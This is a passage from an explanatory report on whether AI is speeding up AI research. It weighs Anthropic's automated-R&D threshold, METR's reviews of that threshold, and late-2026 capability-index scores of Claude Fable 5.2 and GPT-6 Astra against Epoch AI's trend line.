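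Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold depends on how the threshold is worded. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI is responsible for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times, slightly less than the AI-caused doubling that the April policy gave as an example. The July policy requires the overall pace to double and AI to be a plausible cause, and 1.9 is close enough to 2 that the true pace could be on either side, given the error in the estimate. The baseline could also change the result, since the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much may be higher than METR's average for 2024 and 2025.

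Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment or see the redacted parts, thinks the threshold has already been crossed. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR also reviewed the company's August Risk Report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed this early-warning threshold.

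The finding surprised people who follow the question closely. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

### Late-2026 models above the public trend

The public index provides independent but less direct evidence. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored 174 on it, passing the previous record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the score was higher than predicted by the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra.

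Going by the figures given earlier, Fable 5.2 is more than 6 points above Epoch AI's line for reasoning models, or between five and six months ahead of it. The line reached 147 in late May 2025, and at 14 points a year it would reach between 167 and 168 by early November 2026. That gap is about twice the distance between the line and the top of Epoch AI's 90 percent band in late 2024. Measured from the previous record, the lead is only about two months, because GPT-6 Astra was already above the line.

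OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also appears to be above the line. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes it and Fable 5.2 as the two models at the top of the index. If it scores higher than GPT-6 Astra's 169, it is above the old line, which does not reach 169 until mid-December 2026. Models above the line from two companies are better evidence of an acceleration than a single model from one. But all of these models came out within a few months of each other, so later releases are needed to show whether the slope has changed. Bogaart and colleagues stress that Fable 5.2's score is just one data point, even though AI's contribution to research could explain it.

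The scores are also still changing. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, an earlier analysis by Lee at Epoch AI, put GPT-6 Astra at 166, only about a point above the line for early September. Its later score of 169 is 4 points above the line. Epoch AI has since switched to a Bayesian method, but this changed scores by only about a point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, so it probably does not explain the whole revision. The new method makes the uncertainty easier to see. GPT-6 Astra has a 99 percent probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72 percent probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

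A single index can also hide which skills improved. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. The software score is probably more relevant to a feedback loop in AI research than the mathematics score, and performance on ordinary research work may be more relevant than either. Hong gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.
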